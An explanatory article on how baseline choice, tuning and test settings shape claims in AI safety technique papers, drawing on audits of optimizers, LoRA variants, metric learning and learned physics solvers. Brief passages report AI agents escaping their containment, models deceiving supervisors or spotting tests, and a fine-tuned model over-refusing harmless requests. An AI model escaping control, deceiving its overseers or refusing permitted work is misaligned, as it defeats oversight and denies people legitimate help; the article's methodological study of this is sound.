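# Baselines and test settings in papers that propose AI safety techniques

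## What a claim that a safety technique works consists of

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, or for noticing when it is about to. Researchers usually introduce one in a technique paper, whose main claim is that a proposed method does some job better than the alternatives. To support the claim, they run the method and at least one alternative, the baseline, on the same test and compare the scores. How much a reader learns from the comparison depends on how good the baseline was and what the test measured.

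Three examples give an idea of the range:

- A lie detector reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that are false although the model holds the correct information.
- An unlearning method removes dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons.
- A steering method shifts a model's behaviour while it runs, for instance towards admitting uncertainty.

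*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seventeen kinds of technical safeguard, from filtering training data to watermarks, and pairs nearly every benefit with a shortcoming. For example, unlearning can target a specific capability, but current algorithms can be fragile and can damage other capabilities. Monitoring a model's internal activity can be an efficient way to detect deception, but it is not yet reliable.

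### Language models and the ways of acting on them

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a given text, one short piece at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Chatbots and AI agents both run on language models. Agents use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps.

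Prompting means writing instructions into the model's input. It takes almost no effort and requires no access to the weights, so it is often the first thing a competent user tries.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on more examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and most unlearning methods are a form of it. Variants that use fewer computing resources, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), train a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged.

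A model's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. Each layer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. These numbers change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect some property, such as whether a statement is false, from a model's internal activity. The usual linear probe takes this activity as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. It reads the activity without changing the model's output.

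Steering changes a model's output by altering its internal activity while it runs. In the simplest version, a researcher replaces the activity *h* with *h* + α*w*, where *w* is a fixed list of numbers called the steering vector and α sets the strength. One method, difference-in-means, computes *w* by averaging the activity over examples that express a concept and subtracting the average over examples that do not.

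A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. It needs no labelled examples. Another language model typically then writes a description of each feature. Researchers can read off how active a feature is, as with a probe, or add it to the model's activity, as with a steering vector.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an undesirable trait so that they can test methods on it. For example, they might train a model to deceive its supervisors, then check whether a lie detector catches it. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other animals. Researchers dispute how far results on AI model organisms apply to traits that arise unplanned.

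### Four choices inside one sentence

Whether "technique T beats baseline B" is true depends on the two methods and on four choices the researchers made: which baseline they ran, how well they tuned it, which setting they compared the methods in, and which measure they used to score them.

In *Baselines and Oracles*, the machine learning researcher Ofir Nachum defines a baseline as a straightforward application of existing methods. To find one, Nachum recommends that researchers imagine a practitioner who has the problem but no interest in novelty or publication, and ask what that person would try first. A baseline is weak if it falls short of that standard, for example because it is out of date, untuned, or denied information that the proposed method received.

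Tuning means searching for the choices that make a method work best, such as its learning rate or prompt wording. Authors have usually spent months doing this for their own technique, whether or not they call it tuning. The setting is the model, task, data and constraints under which the methods are compared. Strictly, it also includes the measure of success, but changing the measure alone can reverse a result, so it helps to consider it separately.

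An invented example shows how much a result can depend on tuning and setting. Suppose T is a new probe for catching lies, and B is a second language model prompted to read the conversation and judge whether the speaker is lying. The score is the percentage of lies caught when one in a hundred honest answers is wrongly flagged as a lie. The conversations are short answers to factual questions in setting 1 and long negotiations over a price in setting 2. B with default values uses the first prompt the researchers thought of, while tuned B uses the best of thirty prompts they tried on practice conversations.

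| Method | Setting 1: factual answers | Setting 2: negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| T | 80 | 78 |
| B, default values | 74 | not run |
| B, tuned | 81 | 60 |

Suppose three teams compare technique T with baseline B. The first tests them on factual answers, uses the default prompt for B, and reports that T wins by six points. The second runs the same test but spends an afternoon improving B's prompt, and reports that B wins by one. The third tunes B just as carefully but tests on negotiations, and reports that T wins by eighteen. All three reports are accurate, and they differ because the teams chose different prompts or test settings.

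If the test contains 2,000 lies and the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 81 is about 1.3 points, so T and tuned B are tied on factual answers. The six-point lead is well outside that error and would be statistically significant. It is still misleading because it mostly reflects the prompt, and better prompting alone adds seven points.

The eighteen points are a better reason to adopt T, at least for someone who needs to monitor negotiations, but they are a poor guide to its value elsewhere. If one team had run both settings and published only the negotiations, the result would have overstated how well T works. This is setting-selection bias, which occurs when researchers report only the settings in which their technique happened to do well.

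### The same choices in a real comparison

The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all four choices on real models. It compared about a dozen methods on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a language model wrote texts that did or did not express them.

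They scored each method on two tasks, detection and steering. In detection, the method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In steering, the method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A judging model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

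| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Whether probes or SAEs do better depends on the measure. Probes are far better at detection (0.940 against 0.695), while SAEs are better at steering (0.165 against 0.098). Uneven tuning is an unlikely explanation, since each method was tuned separately. For steering, fourteen strengths were tried per concept. The best was chosen on half of the instructions and scored on the other half.

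Whether SAEs look useful for steering depends on the baseline. A paper that proposed them could truthfully report that they score two thirds higher than probes, even though the same SAEs score less than a fifth as high as prompting.

The last row shows the effect of tuning. Wu and colleagues first chose the SAE feature whose description matched the concept, then used labelled training examples to choose the feature instead. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so it easily beats the SAE under the first method and roughly ties with it under the second. The steering score fell slightly under the second method.

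The setting mattered most for the paper's own new method, ReFT-r1, which learns detection and steering together. At the earlier layer of the smaller model, its steering score was close to that of prompting, at 0.633 against 0.698. At the later layer of the larger model, it scored 0.401 against 1.072. The paper reports results for all four layers. If it had reported only the most favourable one, it could have called ReFT-r1 competitive with prompting, and every number would still have been correct.

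These figures come from synthetic texts and from models that are small by current standards. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to shallow feature descriptions, so the exact ranking may change. The finding that the ranking depends on the four choices is harder to dismiss, because it comes from methods that one team ran on the same data.

A safety measure can also make a useless model look safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems that work as researchers propose fine-tuning methods, and each method receives a score and must also pass several checks. In one run, the method with the highest score was ruled out by the check for over-refusal because the resulting model turned down too many harmless requests.

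Whether an unlearning method works also depends on the test setting. A method may do very well when testers only question the model, but fail when they retrain it on a little of the forgotten material. Retraining is the realistic threat for models that anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) therefore calls for methods that remove dangerous knowledge durably and for tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in.

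A setting can also leave too little room for any method to win. Nachum recommends running an oracle alongside the baselines to get a rough ceiling on performance. An oracle is a solution that breaks the rules of the problem, for instance by using information that a real user would lack. He describes trying for two months to improve one component of a system, and stopping when he put in an ideal, handmade version and performance did not change. If an oracle in the invented example reached only 82 on factual answers, T at 80 and tuned B at 81 would both be near the ceiling and would be hard to rank in that setting.

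### Why practical use does not correct the record

In much of engineering, a mistaken comparison does limited damage because people discover the mistake when they use the product. If a new speech recognition method adds nothing, customers see the same errors in their transcripts as before. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker concerned with AI risk, contrasts AI safety with car safety. Manufacturers crash test cars and drivers try them on quiet roads, so failures can be observed while the stakes are still low. A fault that slips through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall.

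The failures that worry safety researchers most have not happened. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a set of hypothesised scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some of the experts they survey find the extreme versions implausible, while others consider human extinction plausible. The question was still being debated in September 2026, when ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covered new warnings from the industry.

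Milder failures happen, and more often than they used to. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the software environments meant to contain them. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape users' control, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Misuse is even more visible. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. Members of the public regularly try to defeat techniques meant to block such attacks, so the developer of a technique that adds nothing has a fair chance of finding out.

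If a company installs a detector for strategic deception and it raises no alarms for a year, the company can't tell whether the model never deceived anyone or the detector missed every case. The results of training a model to be honest are similarly ambiguous. Karnofsky points out that if researchers observe fewer deceptive acts after such training, the model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. He also wrote that AI systems could not yet show the behaviour that most needed study, but Bengio and colleagues have since reported simple deception in laboratory tests. They also report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

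A useless safety technique can stay in use for a long time. It wastes money and computing power, and it may be used in place of a cheaper and better alternative. A developer who trusts it may also release a model too early. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that companies differ widely in how much they disclose.

The supply of techniques is growing fast. The automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposed 1,601 methods. Most were versions of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 63% included a way to keep the model close to its original state. With so many similar candidates, someone has to work out which ones improve on plain fine-tuning. For failures that nobody has yet seen in use, the published comparison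 is almost the only evidence.

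## Giving the baseline the same tuning

In the invented example of the lie detector, an afternoon's work on the baseline's prompt turned a six-point win for the technique into a one-point loss. To rule out wins of that kind, researchers have to tune both methods equally, which means keeping three things the same:

- the search budget, so that the baseline gets as many tries as the technique
- the validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing the best version of each method, separate from the test data that give the final score
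- the surrounding components, such as the underlying model, the training data and any preprocessing

### What a one-sided search is worth

A configuration is one complete set of choices, such as a learning rate, a batch size and a prompt. Suppose T and B are the same method under two names, and the true performance of the method's configurations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The researchers try 50 configurations of T and report the best, but run B once, with a default configuration that is no better or worse than a random pick.

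The best of *n* draws from a standard bell curve has an expected value of ∫ x·n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ is the height of the curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve below x. For 50 draws this comes to 2.25. T therefore beats B by about 2.25 points on average, although the two are identical. It comes out ahead in 50 of every 51 such comparisons, since B's single draw has only one chance in 51 of being the highest. The lead shrinks as B gets more tries:

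| Configurations of B tried | Average lead of T (best of 50) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0 |

Replication does not reveal this error, because the chosen configuration of T really is better than the default configuration of B. A second team that runs both on fresh data will find the same 2.25 points, whereas a lead that came from lucky measurements would disappear. The team has to tune B again to discover that the method itself adds nothing.

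The assumption that the default performs like a random pick can be wrong. A carefully chosen default is better than a random pick, which makes the gap smaller, but a default copied from another model or dataset may be much worse.

### The same settings are not the same tuning

Different methods need different settings, so running them all with identical settings can be as misleading as not tuning the baseline at all. Many papers use identical settings in an attempt to be fair.

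*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows this for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers. The paper compares plain LoRA with nine proposed improvements, tuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, separately for each method. One of the nine, PiSSA, differs from LoRA only in the starting values of the added numbers. The table gives the accuracy of a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, on mathematics problems after fine-tuning with each method at a batch size of 64.

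| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.00011 | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that compared PiSSA with LoRA only at a learning rate of 0.00011 would report that PiSSA wins by four points, while one that used only 0.0011 would report that LoRA wins by four. When each method is run at its own best learning rate, they differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between training runs.

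The best learning rate depends partly on the curvature of the error surface. Near a minimum, the error along one direction behaves like λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. A method that starts where the curvature is ten times higher therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues measured roughly ten times as much curvature for PiSSA as for LoRA, and found that PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

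On that model, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other. The gaps on other models and tasks were mostly under two points, and no variant led consistently. Earlier papers had reported far larger gains, usually with untuned learning rates. A second comparison, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), found a similar pattern. On a set of language-understanding tasks, several variants beat LoRA at low learning rates, but only RaSA clearly beat LoRA's best result. Lee and colleagues also name an exception they did not test, LoRA-One, which still showed a gain of about 2% after its authors swept the learning rate thoroughly.

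### The metric-learning audit

The best-known demonstration that unequal tuning can mislead a whole field is *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search and face verification. Papers in the field had claimed rapid progress, often reporting more than twice the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined how those papers had made their comparisons.

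One problem was that the networks changed along with the methods. Researchers in this field start from a network already trained on a large image collection, and some starting networks are much better than others. The table gives the percentage of images in three standard datasets whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class before any metric learning.

| Dataset | GoogleNet | BN-Inception | ResNet50 |
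|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Cars | 33.9 | 46.9 | 43.5 |
| Products | 45.2 | 50.7 | 52.9 |

A widely cited 2017 paper ran its own method on ResNet50 and compared it with others' results on GoogleNet, which gave it an advantage of seven to ten points. Smaller differences also went unreported. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, but the paper did not mention this. According to a note in the code, freezing added two points on the bird images.

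The old methods also looked worse than they were. The contrastive loss, introduced in 2006, is used to train a model on pairs of images. A 2016 implementation used only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 images would supply 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of running the method themselves. Most also tuned on the test set by checking test accuracy at intervals during training and reporting the best value.

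Musgrave and colleagues then re-ran fourteen methods on the same network, with the same image processing. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of automated search, using only the first half of the classes. They split those classes into four parts, and in each round they trained on three parts and validated on the fourth, in rotation. They tested on the second half of the classes, training each method's best configuration ten times and averaging the results.

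Under these conditions, the trend from 2006 to 2019 was roughly flat. The contrastive loss scored highest on birds, at 68.1%. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and on products it scored 73.1%, against 76.2%. Both gaps are larger than the error margins, so some newer methods do improve on the contrastive loss, but by far less than the claimed doubling.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found a similar pattern in a field closer to AI safety. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to do this, and many papers propose replacements. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave DPO and seven rivals the same preliminary fine-tuning stage and tried at least six values of a scaling parameter and four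 learning rates for each method. Two of the rivals originally had neither the separate stage nor the parameter, and adding them improved both methods. After tuning, every rival did about as well as DPO or worse. Methods that compare the two answers directly still tended to beat methods that score each answer separately.

### The optimizer audit

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has been the usual choice for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Many papers propose replacements that supposedly reach the same quality with 1.4 to 2 times less training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

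They found that many of the claimed gains depended on a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, with a learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning only the learning rate for a model with 100 million weights made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the disputed speedups. Using the same settings for every optimizer did not make the comparison fair either, because the best weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer.

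The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and training length, they changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the final error by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved.
2. They identified which settings had to change with scale and re-tuned only those on six larger combinations.
3. They fitted a curve to the best values and used it to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion weights, where a full search for every optimizer would have cost too much.

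The speedup is the amount of training text AdamW would need to match the rival optimizer's error, divided by the amount the rival used. The estimate for AdamW comes from a curve fitted to how its error falls as the amount of training text grows.

They compared the optimizers only at the end of training, because rankings during training are unreliable. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during a run, and error curves can cross several times as it falls. Some settings also produce quick early progress followed by a plateau. *ARO* (2026), which proposes its own optimizer, warns of a related bias in comparisons of how soon each method reaches a target error. If the new optimizer has a shorter schedule, it finishes lowering its learning rate while AdamW's is still high, so AdamW looks worse than it would at the end of its own run.

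With this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer showed in benchmark scores. After the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98%.

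### Whether the audit under-tuned the new methods

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the shrinking speedup in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They trained models of similar shapes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, and found that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. They tuned thoroughly on the smallest model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for the larger ones. When they applied scaling rules suited to AdamW to Muon, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

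Small mistakes in tuning matter because a model's error falls very slowly as computing power grows. If the error is proportional to C⁻ᵅ, where C is computing power, a small relative change in error corresponds to a relative change in computing power 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, so a 2% difference in error can mean a 40% difference in computing power. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, two adjustments to AdamW lowered its error by about 1%. At the same α, that corresponds to about 20% of the computing power, twice the advantage they measured for Muon at 1.2 billion weights.

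Details of the earlier audit give the objection some support. Its second phase re-tuned four settings for AdamW, including weight decay, but only the learning rate for Muon. It kept Muon's other settings fixed because one value of each was close to optimal across the smaller models. At 1.2 billion weights, however, the audit checked its predicted settings for AdamW with a full search and reports no such check for Muon. Qiu and colleagues tested their settings on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimizers, and found no improvement. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes, so weight decay may not explain the whole disagreement.

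A follow-up from the first team, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), narrows the gap. The team again found a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant, the speedup rose to 20–30%. The modified Muon also beat AdamW at 8 billion weights, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for both runs by hand. Together, the three papers suggest that matrix-based optimizers have an advantage at around a billion weights, though the claims of a twofold gain remain unsupported. The size of the advantage seems to depend on how researchers control the growth of the weights.

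A method can also clearly beat a baseline that received the same tuning. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested seven optimizers on four tasks with a single tuning protocol. On two tasks, no alternative beat AdamW, and on a third the gains were under 0.3%. On the fourth, a text dataset, Muon and another optimizer beat AdamW by a wide margin.

The metric-learning audit had a similar flaw on a smaller scale, though this time the shared setting put a new method at a disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 for every method, and FastAP, a recent method, did poorly. When they raised the batch size to 256 on the bird images, FastAP caught up with the rest.

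An audit that finds no advantage therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a paper that finds one. Readers can check whether the best value of each setting was well inside the range searched, since a best value at the edge suggests a better one lies beyond it. They can also look for a test like Qiu and colleagues' doubling and halving, which takes a few extra runs per method.

### Trials, computing power or human effort

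Equal budgets can mean equal numbers of trials, equal computing power or equal human effort, and each choice favours different methods. Trying a new prompt takes seconds, while a new fine-tuning configuration can take hours. An equal number of trials therefore gives the fine-tuning method far more computing power, while equal computing power allows thousands of prompts to be tried.

The best-of-*n* calculation suggests that a difference in the number of configurations tried matters less once both sides have had a serious search. Going from one configuration to 50 adds 2.25 standard deviations, but going from 50 to 1,000 adds only one more. Trying many more configurations for a baseline that takes little compute therefore rarely puts a good technique at a serious disadvantage.

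The calculation assumes that the search range contains good configurations, and people choose that range. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, show how much work choosing a suitable range can take. They set out to match LARS, a specialised optimizer that held speed records on an image-classification benchmark, using Nesterov momentum, a standard method from the 1980s. Both methods had a median accuracy of 75.97%, and Nesterov momentum reached the target in 34 of 50 runs, against 35 for LARS. The final recipe needed only a few changes from the LARS one, but to find it the team ran a series of searches, revised the ranges after each, and went through the LARS code for useful tricks. One trick, which exempted certain weights from a penalty, was essential for both methods. They conclude that meaningful comparisons need "independent and equally intensive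 tuning efforts".

Tuning effort is hard to measure, but researchers can at least apply to the baseline every trick they find while developing the new method. AI agents may also help, since researchers can give an agent the same instructions and budget for tuning each method.

Researchers can also report a curve of scores across tuning budgets instead of choosing a single budget. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine tasks, from translation to speech recognition. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the configurations and estimated the best score a user could expect from trying any number between one and 100. An optimizer called DiLoCo was best for users who could try up to five configurations, but others overtook it at larger budgets.

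The resources used for tuning are separate from those needed to use the method afterwards. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) points out that an optimizer may need less text but more time per step, or less memory but more text. Researchers comparing methods should state which of these resources they count.

### Methods whose merit is that they need no tuning

Equal tuning can hide a real advantage. A user with little time may prefer a technique that works well on the first try to one that does better only after a long search. Kasimbeg and colleagues measured this by comparing each optimizer's score when they chose the best configuration for each task with its score when they used one configuration for all nine. Higher scores mean faster training, and a configuration failed if its average score across the tasks was 0.20 or less.

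| Optimizer | Tuned for each task | One configuration for all | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1% |

Muon is clearly the fastest with separate tuning, while NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly ahead with a single configuration. DiLoCo is the slowest at its best but rarely fails. A technique paper can claim that its method is better when tuned or, separately, that it is better without tuning, as long as it treats the baseline the same way. To support the second claim, it should run both methods with good defaults. Comparing a new method's carefully chosen default with one the baseline inherited from an old paper repeats the best-of-50 error.

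A good default comes from earlier tuning. The single configuration in the table is the best of 100 on the same nine tasks, so it may do less well on other tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues' public leaderboard partly addresses this by requiring each entry to use one configuration throughout and counting any time it spends adjusting itself during a run.

The leaderboard also shows how easily a well-tuned baseline can be mistaken for a new method. An entry under the name AdEMAMix came second out of thirteen. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past training steps to AdamW and phases it in gradually. This entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but the longest task lasted about 113,000, so the average hardly took effect and the entry was in practice a very well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the average came twelfth.

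## How often published comparisons use a weak baseline

The audits of metric learning and optimizers covered a small number of well-known methods, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a paper is to use a weak baseline. That requires collecting many papers and judging the baseline in each one. Two teams have done this in areas of engineering where machine learning competes with conventional software. Nobody appears to have published such a count for AI safety.

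### Reproduction, re-testing and comparison

An audit of published results can ask three different questions:

- Reproduction: does the released code run and give the number in the paper?
- Re-testing: does the number hold up when another team writes its own code or uses new data?
- Comparison: did the authors compare their method with the right alternative?

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, surveyed 101 papers and found that researchers use "reproducible" for all three questions and several others. They also point out that a strictly reproducible result can be meaningless if the original comparison contained an error.

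*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 18 neural methods for recommending items such as products or films. The audit could reproduce seven of them with reasonable effort. Simple heuristics often beat six of those seven, which checking only whether the code ran would not have revealed.

### Learned solvers for fluid equations

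The best-known count of weak baselines comes from computational physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to solve partial differential equations with neural networks. These equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed and pressure change over space and time. A conventional solver typically divides space into a grid and computes an approximate solution on it. A finer grid is more accurate but takes longer. A trained network can produce an approximate answer quickly, and many papers report that it is hundreds or thousands of times faster than a conventional solver.

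McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or cost with a conventional solver's. They searched the publications of researchers they knew to work in the area, then all articles that cited one of two key papers. Whenever an article qualified, they added its co-authors to their list of researchers. By April 2023 they had 258 researchers and 358 candidate articles, of which 82 met the criteria. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better than the conventional solver, four reported that it did worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

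For each of the 76 articles, McGreivy and Hakim took the main claim, usually from the abstract, and checked it against two rules:

- Equal accuracy: the authors must compare the two methods at the same accuracy or at the same running time.
- Efficient baseline: the conventional solver must be an efficient one for the equation in question.

Papers often broke the equal-accuracy rule by comparing their network's speed with that of the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. The solver itself runs much faster on a coarse grid, where it is less accurate, so this comparison doesn't show that the network is faster at equal accuracy.

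Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule and therefore used a weak baseline. The table of verdicts shows at least 41 breaches of the equal-accuracy rule and 25 of the efficient-baseline rule, and some articles broke both. Two more articles were doubtful, and the 14 that made a fair comparison tended to show smaller gains.

These verdicts depend on the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, but they passed an article whenever they were unsure. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies about 23 of the articles. In six replies, the authors disagreed with the verdict. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in response to what they learned.

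They also re-ran ten of the results against a stronger baseline. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the neural network. The table shows five of the ten.

| Learned solver | Published result | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
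| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Network that assists a coarse flow simulation | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Network for the Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Reproducing a comparison may not reveal that its baseline was weak. "Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations" reports that its network took 0.005 seconds, while a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds on a grid of 256 by 256 points. Anyone who repeats that measurement should find a similar gap. McGreivy and Hakim used a more sophisticated solver, which needed a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. The network was then only seven times faster, and it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop.

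The ten re-runs support the verdicts but do not give a failure rate for the field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, for which they could build a strong baseline themselves.

### Comparisons that never reach print

A count of weak baselines covers only published comparisons. If researchers tend to leave out comparisons in which their own method loses, the methods look better in the literature than they are, even when every published baseline is strong.

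In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, McGreivy and Hakim found that 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. Some articles gave running times for only some of their equations. Three compared the network with a strong baseline in the text but a weaker one in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim also describe a natural experiment involving physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a popular type of learned solver that specialists know is much slower than conventional solvers. Only five of the 60 PINN articles they collected mentioned the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a learned solver outperformed a conventional one.

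This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because an article could only enter the group of 76 if it reported a speed comparison, while the PINN articles faced no such requirement. Of the seven PINN articles that reported the comparison anywhere in the text, five put it in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the winners. The more informative figure is that 53 of the 60 PINN articles never reported a large and well-known disadvantage, though some researchers may have thought it too obvious to mention.

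### An audit of topology optimization

Topology optimization uses software to decide where a structure should have material, for example to make a bracket as stiff as possible for its weight. Conventional programs start from a rough layout and improve it step by step, solving the equations of mechanical equilibrium each time. A trained network can propose a layout almost at once, but that layout may be less stiff, so a fair comparison has to measure how long the conventional program takes to reach the same stiffness.

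Yang and Wang adapted the two rules from the fluid-equation audit to this field in October 2026. They searched four databases, used a language model to screen the results, and drew a random sample. Many sampled articles were paywalled or unreadable, and others did not qualify, which left 57. The main claim was about speed or cost in 28 of these and only about the quality of the designs in the other 29. Two language models independently applied the rules to each article, and a third settled their disagreements.

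The models classified 8 of the 28 speed claims (29%) as breaking a rule. With so few articles, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 49%. All eight broke the equal-quality rule, and seven of them compared a quick prediction with a full conventional run even though the predicted designs were measurably worse. One article's timings implied that its network was 3,913 times faster, but the network's designs were about 4% less stiff on average, and that average excluded the 4% of designs that came out in disconnected pieces.

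### Why one audit found 79% and the other 29%

The two percentages do not measure the same thing. The largest difference is in how the teams judged whether a baseline was efficient:

| | Fluid equations | Topology optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged | 76 | 28 |
| Sample | every qualifying article the team could find | random, openly accessible articles only |
| Unequal accuracy or quality | at least 41 (54%) | 8 (29%) |
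| Inefficient baseline | 25 (33%) | 0 |
| Either fault | 60 (79%) | 8 (29%) |

McGreivy and Hakim know the numerical methods for fluid equations well enough to fail a baseline for belonging to a class of methods far less efficient than the best one for that equation, and they did so in 13 of the 25 cases. Yang and Wang required evidence of inefficiency that was either stated in the article or measured, and such evidence was almost never available. Only one of the 28 articles named the program that solved its equations, and none fully described what its timings included. The models could not judge efficiency in 15 cases and had an unproven suspicion in 11. Only two articles passed on stated evidence. The zero in the table therefore does not mean that the baselines were efficient.

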